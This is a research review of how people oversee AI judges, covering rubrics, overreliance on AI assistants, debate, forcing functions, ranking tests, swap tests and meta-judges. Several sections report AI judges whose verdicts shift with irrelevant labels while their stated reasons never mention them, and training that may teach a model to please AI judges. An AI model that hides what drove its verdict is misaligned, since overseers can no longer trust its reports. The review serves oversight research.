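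Part of this increase probably doesn't reflect better judgement. The revision dropped four items, including one about plots, where the models had matched the experts only about 10 per cent of the time. Dropping the worst items raises agreement even if nobody judges the remaining ones better, and the checklist no longer covers whether those plots are there. Van der Kuil and colleagues also converted the experts' old answers to fit the revised items instead of having experts answer again. They report agreement of 0.60 and 0.61 on two new sets of studies, but didn't try the old checklist on those.

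Agreement on individual items can also rise while agreement on the overall ranking falls. GPT-5 mini's kappa with the human rater rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between their rankings of the 38 studies by total score fell from 0.63 to 0.41. That correlation rose for the other four models. A team that uses a checklist to rank AI judges should test the ranking as well as the individual answers.

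### Changing the criteria along the way

Many of these problems come from deciding on the criteria before seeing the cases, but raters can revise their criteria. Love and colleagues compared their scores after 14 manuscripts, found parts of their rubric unclear and rewrote it. In *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*, two raters using the RQI compared scores after the first 20 pairs of reviews and settled their main differences in interpretation. Cases can also suggest new criteria. Someone who hadn't thought to check whether a request is feasible may well think of it when an answer points out that it isn't.

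But people can fit the criteria to a verdict they already prefer. An overseer who likes one judge's confident style might add "states a clear conclusion" to the rubric and then feel that the rubric supports choosing that judge. To avoid this, the experts who wrote the rubrics for *RubricBench* did so without seeing the answers. Raters who settle their differences by discussion can also agree more without becoming more accurate, like Han and Kim's judges. Love and colleagues' figures combine reviews rated before and after their revision, so we can't tell from them whether the revision helped.

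A team could get most of the benefit by revising the rubric on a practice set that includes disputes experts have already settled. It would then stop changing the wording, test the rubric on new cases, and rescore any earlier ones that still matter. Han and Kim similarly used a fifth of their data to find the contested clauses and the rest to test the result. The final version could still end with an open question about whether the evaluator made or missed any serious error that the other items don't cover. If overseers keep reporting the same error there, it should probably become a rubric item.

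## When does AI assistance help a human judge, and when does it cause overreliance?

A rubric gives a person questions to answer, while an AI assistant can also supply the answers. Time (2026) contrasts this with earlier tools: people used notebooks to remember and calculators to do arithmetic, but they can now also hand over the analysis and the decision. An overseer with an assistant may judge better than before, or may just repeat its verdict.

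### Measuring reliance

Researchers distinguish helpful assistance from overreliance by comparing people who have the assistant with people who don't, separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Overreliance lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong, while underreliance leaves mistakes uncorrected when it is right.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who solved short reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions determined whether the chatbot gave right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. If these effects stay the same and the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, overall accuracy changes by

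25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15 points.

The net change in people's overall accuracy is positive whenever the AI is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, they gain 21 points. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that its overseers had become 15 points worse at catching the AI's errors, which is what they were there to do.

People also became more confident when they used the chatbot, even after errors. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny. The pattern persisted under time pressure and in a version with payment and feedback on each puzzle.

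These measurements require someone to know the right answers. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements for errors in how they showed the product. When reviewers could see AI judges' findings, a majority of them found errors in 58 per cent of scenes. Two reviewers who couldn't see the findings marked 26 per cent on average. The findings probably influenced people a lot, but these figures can't show whether the findings helped people notice real errors or made them see errors that weren't there.

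*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports how often reviewers with an AI assistant followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided reviewers got right. The reviewers had to check whether each case met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a court's ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit. Aided reviewers sometimes followed wrong recommendations in this way, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

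### Evidence without a verdict

Some parts of an AI assistant's output cause more overreliance than others. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested these parts separately at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot, and trained fact-checkers established which were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how many of the usable runs gave the same verdict.

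The AI was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 80.6 per cent of the time. But people had a chance to improve on the AI on the 280 sentences where no more than 62 per cent of its runs agreed, because it was right about only 60.5 per cent of those.

Ten separate groups, with 72 people each on average, then rated sentences with different parts of the AI's output on screen. These are some of the results for the 280 unsure sentences:

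| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Jain and colleagues don't state the 45 per cent figure, but it follows from the other figures in its row. They report unaided accuracy as 69.3 per cent beside a chart and 67.3 per cent in the appendix. The lower figure fits the breakdown in the table, so the evidence probably raised accuracy by six points rather than four.

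Showing reasoning and verdicts together helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Quoted evidence was the only display that reliably helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance, but a verdict alone did not reliably do so. Every version of the assistant carried warnings that it could be misleading. In another experiment, people still over-relied on the verdicts even though they could double their pay by getting at least 80 per cent right.

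The evidence may have done no harm partly because much of it was good. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, but it could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the right quotation. Somebody who saw only the quotation could then do better than the AI. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can cope with misleading or one-sided evidence.

This is also difficult to apply to nested judgements. A fact-checker can work without seeing the AI's verdict, but someone who checks an AI judge is checking the verdict itself, so a team can only delay showing it. In the dispute about step 3, the team could first show the person steps 1 and 3 and ask whether step 3 is valid, then reveal the two judges' responses.

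### Giving people the unsure cases

Jain and colleagues also tried dividing the work, accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and using people's majority verdict for the 280 sentences where it was unsure. This raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 per cent to 89.3 per cent with unaided people, and to 91.3 per cent with people who saw the evidence. People and AI together therefore did better than either alone, which is rare when the AI is the better judge.

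The evidence may not account for all of the last two points. The experiment with evidence was open to everyone who had taken part before, so its raters had probably had more practice than the unaided raters they were compared with. In a later round, with still more experienced raters, the same division of work gave 90.3 per cent without any aid and 90.5 per cent with the evidence. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they tested on, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new sentences.

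The ranking of the displays also changed in the later round. Unaided people now got 74.1 per cent of the unsure sentences right, and showing them evidence no longer reliably helped. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 per cent. This makes sense if skilled people have less to learn from the assistant but can still be swayed by its wrong verdicts. A team that tests a display on new overseers should therefore test it again a few months later.

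Dividing the work by confidence helped much less in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain led. The test used eight of the paper's nine sets of questions, which ranged from graduate-level science to detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 68.9 per cent right, and the majority verdict of people recruited online got 49.9 per cent. Dividing the questions between them by confidence raised the score to 69.3 per cent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even a perfect division could have added no more than 8.9 percentage points. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception questions it was about as informative as a coin toss.

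People in another part of the study saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. On questions where the AI was unsure, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's own 37.7. The gain was 17.4 points when the AI was right and 5.3 points, which was not reliable, when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but people did no worse than they would have alone. By the usual measure, then, the aid failed to help with the AI's errors but did not cause new ones.

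The AI assistant also split each question into smaller ones and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with some questions but not at all with deception. Splitting a question is only useful if the smaller questions still cover what people need to judge. In conversations where people had to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously, the assistant wrote subquestions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none about the suspicious behaviour.

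### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch more errors when they have plenty of time and can look things up. In the study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first said how likely each option was. They then saw an answer by GPT-4, a model from 2023, and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final probabilities.

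Half of them also got six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. This guidance made no reliable difference overall. People with it got 73 per cent of the answers right, and people without it got 74 per cent. GPT-4 answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly, so a participant who accepted all its answers and did no research would have done about as well.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people moved towards its answer after reading it, and moved further after doing research meant to test it. This happened in both groups, so the guidance didn't cause it. One participant wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

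Failing to find evidence against an AI's answer can be a good reason to trust it more. Suppose an AI is right 75 per cent of the time, and a search never turns up evidence against a right answer but exposes half of the wrong ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the AI is right rises to 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5), or 86 per cent. If the search exposes only one wrong answer in ten, the chance rises to only 77 per cent. People go wrong when they treat a weak search as a strong one. The searches here were probably weak, because the subjects were difficult and the guidance was mediocre. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of the guidance's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

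Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But in the reanalysis, conversations about the factual questions were shorter when they led to right answers than when they led to wrong ones, averaging 4.5 turns against 5.6. People did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. This would fit people simply answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

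That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone detecting a mistake. Suppose you know 40 per cent of the answers, and the model gets 70 per cent right whether or not you know them. If you answer the questions you know and accept the model's answers to the rest, you will score 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 82 per cent. But you provide no oversight on the questions you don't know, and those become more common as models take on harder work.

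The length of the conversations doesn't prove that people did this, since hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The reanalysis also found no such pattern for questions about long stories, which people had too little time to read in full. But the reanalysis does show that doing better than the model doesn't prove that people are checking it.

### When explanations help

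An experiment with law-school admission questions had a much more encouraging result. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten questions each. The students had to analyse short written arguments, and everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose questions so that six of the ten answers were right. Each group of 20 students saw something different beside the answers:

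| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

AI explanations increased both kinds of success, whereas in the fact-checking experiment the reasoning and verdicts together increased one and reduced the other. But each group had only 20 students, who each judged four wrong answers, so the middle column is based on 38 successes out of 80 versus 22 out of 80, on only four questions. The researchers also report the same test result for this column and for overall accuracy, and one of the two is probably an error.

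The AI's accuracy doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree, since it was 60 per cent here and 60.5 per cent on the unsure sentences. ChatGPT-5 may well have written better explanations than the older model behind the fact-checker, but neither experiment measured that.

The kind of task matters more. Cohen and colleagues also gave students visual puzzles, in which they had to work out the missing picture in a pattern. Students without help got 24.6 per cent right, and those who saw an AI's answer got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, but adding explanations to the answer didn't reliably improve scores. When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the right answer only 16.2 per cent of the time. The study used different AI models for the puzzles and the law-school questions, so the task may not be the only reason the results differed. But argument maps also worked better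 for verbal problems than for visual ones.

Verbal and visual tasks may differ in how easily people can check the reasons given for an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies, with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A law-school question has everything the reader needs on the page, so a student can check an explanation such as "this option assumes what it sets out to prove" against the option itself. Checking a sentence about how shapes change across a pattern requires going through the pictures again, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle. In the fact-checking experiment, people could check whether the reasoning followed from the quotations, but they could not easily check whether the search had missed something.

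The explanations also differed in that ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about every option, while the fact-checker's reasoning supported a single verdict. Students therefore still had a comment on the right option when ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong one.

Finally, the two experiments measured different things. The law-school experiment shows that explanations are better than a bare answer, but because it had no unaided group, it doesn't show whether students did better or worse on the AI's four wrong answers than they would have alone. If unaided students would have got 60 per cent of those questions right, then even the 47.5 per cent would reflect overreliance. An experiment could settle much of this by comparing one-sided explanations, explanations of every option and no help on the same questions.

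For now, it seems worth showing an overseer reasons they can check against something on the same screen, such as "Step 1 takes the logarithm of *x* + 1". A reason they can't check this way, such as "This approach is known to fail in such cases", could easily do more harm than good.

### Critics and debates

An assistant can also criticise an answer instead of proposing one. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, pointed out bugs in computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, it did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. It also involved a trade-off, because a critic that lists more real problems tends to invent more false ones too.

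A critique can pull people towards one view even if it leaves the verdict to them. In a test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish much, and nobody knows the right score, but ratings would cluster like this if the critique had replaced four separate opinions with one.

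In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Early results were mixed. In a 2022 study, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the benefit was inconsistent without that advantage.

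Two recent studies that compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time, are more favourable to debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to the AI systems. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

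In the breakdown of results, people switched from a wrong answer to the right one 75 per cent of the time when a lone adviser argued against their answer, but they also gave up a right answer 51 per cent of the time when the adviser argued against it. People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not nearly well enough to be relied on.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those with a single adviser. But the debate group started ten points lower, below what guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. The two groups ended about nine points apart, and with 80 to 90 people in each,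 a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Combining people's verdicts helped somewhat more. Groups that voted after reading the debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, were right 65.3 per cent of the time, up from 45.8 per cent before reading it. Discussion among people after the debate brought no further improvement. Individual judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all individual judgements, so a team could send less confident judgements to someone else.

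An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is too weak a comparison for debate, because real AI systems are usually right. Recchia and colleagues argue that debate should instead be compared with an adviser that gives its best answer. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method had beaten such an adviser. In their preliminary experiment with an older model, people who saw arguments for both answers got 73 per cent right, while the model alone got 75 per cent.

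The same problem arises in Carro and colleagues' study. Five commercial AI models got between 85 and 93 per cent of the study's questions right without debate, while 57.6 per cent of people judged correctly after a debate. People would have done far better by asking one of the models. Debate is meant for situations where we can't trust the model to give its honest answer, so this result doesn't make it useless. But it shows how much accuracy people may have to give up when they make up their own minds.

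The form of a debate matters too. One of the displays Jain and colleagues tested showed two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. People who saw it judged 64.9 per cent of the unsure sentences correctly, which was not reliably different from their accuracy without help. Their accuracy did not rise when the AI was right or fall when it was wrong. They may have ignored the text because there was twice as much of it as in the next longest display. Rahman and colleagues let participants question the debaters over three rounds, and Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words.

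### Answering before looking

If people tend to accept what an AI proposes, one remedy is to have them answer before they see its proposal. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Medicine and aviation have long used such steps. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

*AI Watchdog* concludes from earlier research that forcing functions reduce overreliance more dependably than explanations do, at least for one-off decisions. But it also cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and none of the three forcing functions tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. They failed particularly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

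In several of the studies above, people answered before seeing the AI's answer, but some were still misled. Rahman and colleagues' participants had given a right answer before a single adviser persuaded half of them to change it. Recchia and colleagues' participants had written down a probability and still became more confident in GPT-4's mistakes. None of these studies included a group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so answering first may still have reduced overreliance.

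Answering before seeing the AI's answer probably works best for people who have some basis for their own. In another experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and then see the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, students with the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time, and those with the highest confidence 36 per cent of the time. This difference is useful only if confident students are usually right. Otherwise, they stick to their mistakes and rely on the AI too little.

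The forcing functions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Answering first also takes time, because people must do the whole task themselves, which teams use AI judges largely to avoid. An overseer who can't follow step 3 would be committing to a guess if asked to answer first, so it would be better to let that person write "I can't tell" before seeing the AI's advice. AI advice makes people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial incentive to be accurate (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026).

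A team could limit the extra work by requiring overseers to answer before seeing the assistant's advice in only some cases, say one in ten. Once experts have determined the right answer for some of those cases, the team can count how often overseers changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the advice, and how often they did the reverse.

### What happens to the skill of judging?

All these experiments measure an assistant's effect on the case at hand. Even simple notes make people remember less, and overseers who use an assistant for years might also lose the ability to judge without it.

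In their review of this question, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish learned skills, such as algebra or reading a medical scan, from basic abilities, such as working memory. Skills need practice, so people who leave a task entirely to AI will probably get worse at it. Basic abilities are likely to be more robust. Training on one task does little to improve them in general, so a lack of practice should do little to reduce them.

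Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, describes an experiment in Turkish high schools. Students with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on mathematics practice problems than students who never had one, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints rather than answers did not lower exam scores.

There is almost no evidence about how AI assistance affects people over longer periods. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, looked specifically for studies that report harm and found only 22 recent ones about AI. All of them essentially measured people at a single point in time, though two also had parts lasting weeks. So it is plausible but unproven that overseers lose their judgement after a few years with an assistant.

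Checking disputes between AI judges is a learned skill by this definition, so it can fade. A team could find out whether it is fading by regularly giving its overseers a few cases without the assistant, which would also keep them in practice. These cases would measure unaided accuracy better than the answers overseers give before seeing the assistant's, because people who know that an AI's answer is coming may not try very hard.

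## Can people check an AI judge from its scores and stated reasons?

Overseers can check only a small share of an AI judge's verdicts, with or without an assistant, so teams usually test the judge on a sample first. People decide which answers in the sample are good, or which of two answers is better, and the team compares the judge's verdicts with the people's. If they match often enough, the team uses the judge on thousands of answers that nobody reads.

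A judge that matches people on 180 of 200 answers would probably match them on 85 to 93 per cent of similar answers, but it could do much worse on a different kind of answer. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls AI judges tools "whose validity is local", so a team has to test them on the task it will use them for. The review also notes that people's labels contain errors, so a mismatch isn't always an error by the judge.

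### Right rankings, wrong verdicts

Developers often use a judge to find the best of several AI systems, so they test whether it ranks systems as people do. One popular evaluator, AlpacaEval, gives each system 805 prompts. An AI judge compares each answer with a fixed reference model's answer, and the system's score is the share of comparisons it wins. AlpacaEval's developers reported a correlation of 0.98 between its ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models.

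Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, argue that such tests are too easy. They include strong and weak systems, which are simple to tell apart, whereas developers mostly use judges to compare slightly different versions of the same model. To measure the difference, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of systems. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs.

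They calculated it first for all pairs and then only for pairs whose scores from the evaluator were close:

| Evaluator | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 points | Less than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

A τ of 0.87 means the evaluator and the voters order about 93 per cent of pairs the same way. A τ of 0.20 means they agree on 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Recent papers typically report improvements of about 2 points, so people may not notice many of them. Some of the disagreement could come from the voters, whose ranking is also less certain for systems that are nearly equal, but a 2-point lead is weak evidence either way.

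The choice of reference model matters too. If the reference is far better than both systems, the judge will prefer it every time and both systems will score zero. For each of ten models, Xu and colleagues recalculated the Chatbot Arena ranking using only votes that involved that model. The correlation with the official ranking was always below 0.6. Having fewer votes probably explains part of this, but the result suggests that comparing systems with a single reference can produce a poor ranking even when people give all the verdicts.

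A judge can also rank systems perfectly while getting many individual answers wrong. Suppose system A answers 80 of 100 questions well and system B answers 60 well. The judge approves 80 of A's answers and 60 of B's, so both scores are correct. But it may have approved 15 bad answers from A and rejected 15 good ones, and made 20 mistakes of each kind with B, which would make it wrong about 70 of the 200 answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) therefore recommends also checking agreement label by label. This check matters a great deal to someone settling a single dispute, such as the one about step 3, because the judge's errors cancel out only in the totals.

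### Reasons that leave out the cause

Most AI judges also give reasons for their verdicts. People can catch some errors by checking these reasons against the text, but the reasons may leave out what caused the verdict.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with a *swap test*, which changes a label and keeps everything else the same. The researchers gave two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. The models had to choose the better text in each pair and briefly explain why. Below the texts, the researchers added made-up labels that, for example, dated the first text "recently (in 2025)" and the second "a long time ago (in 1950)". They then swapped the labels and asked again.

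For factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 per cent of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42 per cent when it was labelled 1950. Gemini's figures were 58 and 42 per cent. For stories, the label made a difference of 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

Labels describing the author also changed verdicts. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 62 per cent of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44 per cent when the labels were swapped. Gemini chose the first story 83 per cent of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the other to an AI model, and 61 per cent after the swap. The judges never mentioned a label in their reasons, and instead praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

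A difference of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. The real number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Differences of 3 or 4 points might be due to chance, since the researchers don't report how much the verdicts vary when the labels stay the same.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of labels. These are the results of five judges for the date labels:

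| Judge | Shift towards "2025", factual answers | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards "2025", stories | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

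The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted the most on the stories, by 71 points, and never mentioned the date. GPT-4o's figures are the same as in the 2025 paper, so they probably aren't independent confirmation of that paper's results.

Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when they judged factual answers, but their verdicts still shifted. They also mentioned labels that made hardly any difference. When labels described the writers of factual answers as black or white, Qwen mentioned this in 46 per cent of its reasons, but swapping the labels changed its choices by only 3 points. So an overseer can't tell whether a label affected a verdict by checking whether the stated reasons mention it.

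Letting the date influence a verdict is sometimes reasonable. A factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge that trusts the date label has some reason to prefer a newer answer. That reason is much weaker for stories. Even when the influence is reasonable, if the judge's explanation leaves it out, an overseer won't know to ask whether the date is right.

The experiments' format also made incomplete reasons likely. The judge had to give its choice before its reason, and because language models write text in order, the reason could not have affected the choice. A judge that thinks at length before deciding might reveal more, but both papers cite earlier research in which models failed to mention hints that had changed their answers, even when they reasoned step by step. Newer models have replaced all of these judges, so the exact figures may be a poor guide to current ones.

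### What a swap test can and cannot find

Suppose an AI model has to settle the dispute about step 3, and its prompt describes the second judge as the newer model. It sides with the second judge and gives a sensible reason about logarithms. An overseer could turn this reason into notes, a map or answers to a rubric, but none of these would include the judge's age, because the reason doesn't. If the overseer swaps the descriptions of the two judges and the verdict changes, that shows the descriptions influenced it.

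The overseer can run this test without knowing the right answer. An irrelevant label can't change which answer is better, so if the verdict changes with the label, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. The exception is when the answers are about equally good. A judge that has to pick one may then switch for almost any reason, and the choice matters little. Allowing ties would help separate these cases from serious errors.

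Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, designed a more thorough version that does allow ties. They call a judge *cue-invariant* if irrelevant labels change neither its verdicts nor its explanations. For verdicts, this means

Pr(verdict | texts, label) = Pr(verdict | texts).

Tapwal and colleagues had AI judges compare summaries written by language models with summaries made by older software that copies out sentences. The judges saw them without labels, with true labels, with the labels swapped, with an impressive but meaningless badge, or with swapped labels that the researchers later corrected. The version without labels is useful because researchers who only swap the labels "2025" and "1950" can't tell whether a judge favours new texts or avoids old ones. Tapwal and colleagues also check whether a judge's explanation changes with the label while its verdict stays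 the same, which would suggest that the judge is fitting its reasons to the label.

The study found that the labels had substantial effects, and it tested a remedy. The judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from these notes alone, and the scores determine the ranking. This made the judges' verdicts and explanations considerably more stable. But a stable verdict can still be wrong, and the labels may affect which passages a judge quotes if it sees them while taking notes. Removing the labels is simpler where possible.

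A swap test also finds only influences that somebody thought to test. A judge can pass every test for labels and still prefer whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order would reveal that preference, but someone has to think of doing it. Tone is also harder to test than dates or names, because rewriting a passage to sound less confident may change what it claims.

### Interfaces for checking judges

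Teams often have a person check the AI judge's work before the verdict is final. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a problem with each of the two usual methods. When people correct the judge's scores, they tend to accept the scores it proposes. When they first score long answers on their own, they get no help with a difficult task.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz proposes a different division of labour, in which people choose the facts that matter and AI looks for them. In her example, an expert reads AI answers to a question about avocados, in random order and with the systems' names hidden. The expert highlights a passage about criminal groups in Mexico and writes a note that demand for avocados has led to more crime. An AI model turns this note into a question, which the expert can edit. The expert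 also decides whether an answer must include, should include or should avoid the fact.

Before settling on the wording of a question, the expert can see which answers would match, with a grade from 1 to 5 and the relevant quotations. If the question is too narrow, no answer will match, and if it is too broad, nearly all of them will. When the list of facts is finished, the AI checks every answer against every fact.

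This makes the judge easier to check, because "does this answer explain how demand for avocados led to crime?" is a much narrower question than "how good is this answer?" An overseer can compare the quotation with the fact instead of evaluating an argument about overall quality. The AI also can't add criteria, so it can't introduce a preference for long or confident answers at that stage, though such a preference could still affect what it counts as a match.

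The design has three weak points. Experts choose facts after looking at AI answers, so they may overlook something important that none of the answers mention. An answer can also contain all the right facts and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Finally, experts can change the weights of the facts if the resulting ranking of systems doesn't fit their impression. This could correct a mistake in the list, but it could also make the evaluation confirm what they already believed. A team could reduce this risk by settling the weights on one set of questions and ranking the systems on another.

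EvalGen, a tool that Shankar and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets people revise their criteria while they grade outputs. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* reports that Shankar and colleagues found *criteria drift*, in which people refine their criteria while grading, and some criteria depend on the outputs they happen to see. When the criteria change, people need to regrade the early outputs.

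There is no good evidence that either tool helps people catch a judge's errors. Dietz presents a prototype without a user study or a test of accuracy. Shankar and colleagues' user study was small and qualitative, so it shows more about how people form criteria than about whether the resulting judges are right. Researchers have tested the accuracy of displays of quoted evidence for checking facts, but not for checking judges. A proper test would give people a judge with known errors, including some caused by labels, and count how many errors they find with and without each tool.

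### AI judges that judge other judges

AI models can also do some of the checking. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reviews research on *meta-judges*, AI models that assess the verdicts of other judges. A meta-judge usually gets the original question, the answer, and the judge's verdict and reasons. It may score the verdict, choose the best of several verdicts or combine them into a new one.

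One system in their review uses several AI models to score each verdict against a rubric and keeps only the verdicts that score above a threshold. Its developers report a gain of over 15 per cent in precision, which is the share of the kept verdicts that are right. Precision doesn't count the correct verdicts that the system discards. For example, if a judge is right about 70 of 100 answers and the system keeps 50 of its verdicts, of which 43 are right, precision rises from 70 to 86 per cent. But the system has also discarded 27 correct verdicts and left half the answers without one. This is useful if people can handle the other 50 answers, or if a team is choosing training data and can do without some of it.

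Another system has a single model answer questions, judge its own answers and then judge those judgements, and trains the model on the results. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent, a gain far larger than the 2-point differences that AlpacaEval can hardly detect. But these win rates measure the model's answers rather than its judgements, and an AI judge produced them. If the training taught the model to write answers that AI judges rate highly, its win rate would rise even if people did not find the answers better.

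Meta-judges can also have the same biases as judges. The self-training system's meta-judge preferred longer judgements, and its developers had to correct for this. A different group found that meta-judges were about as biased overall as single judges, although the order of the answers affected them somewhat less.

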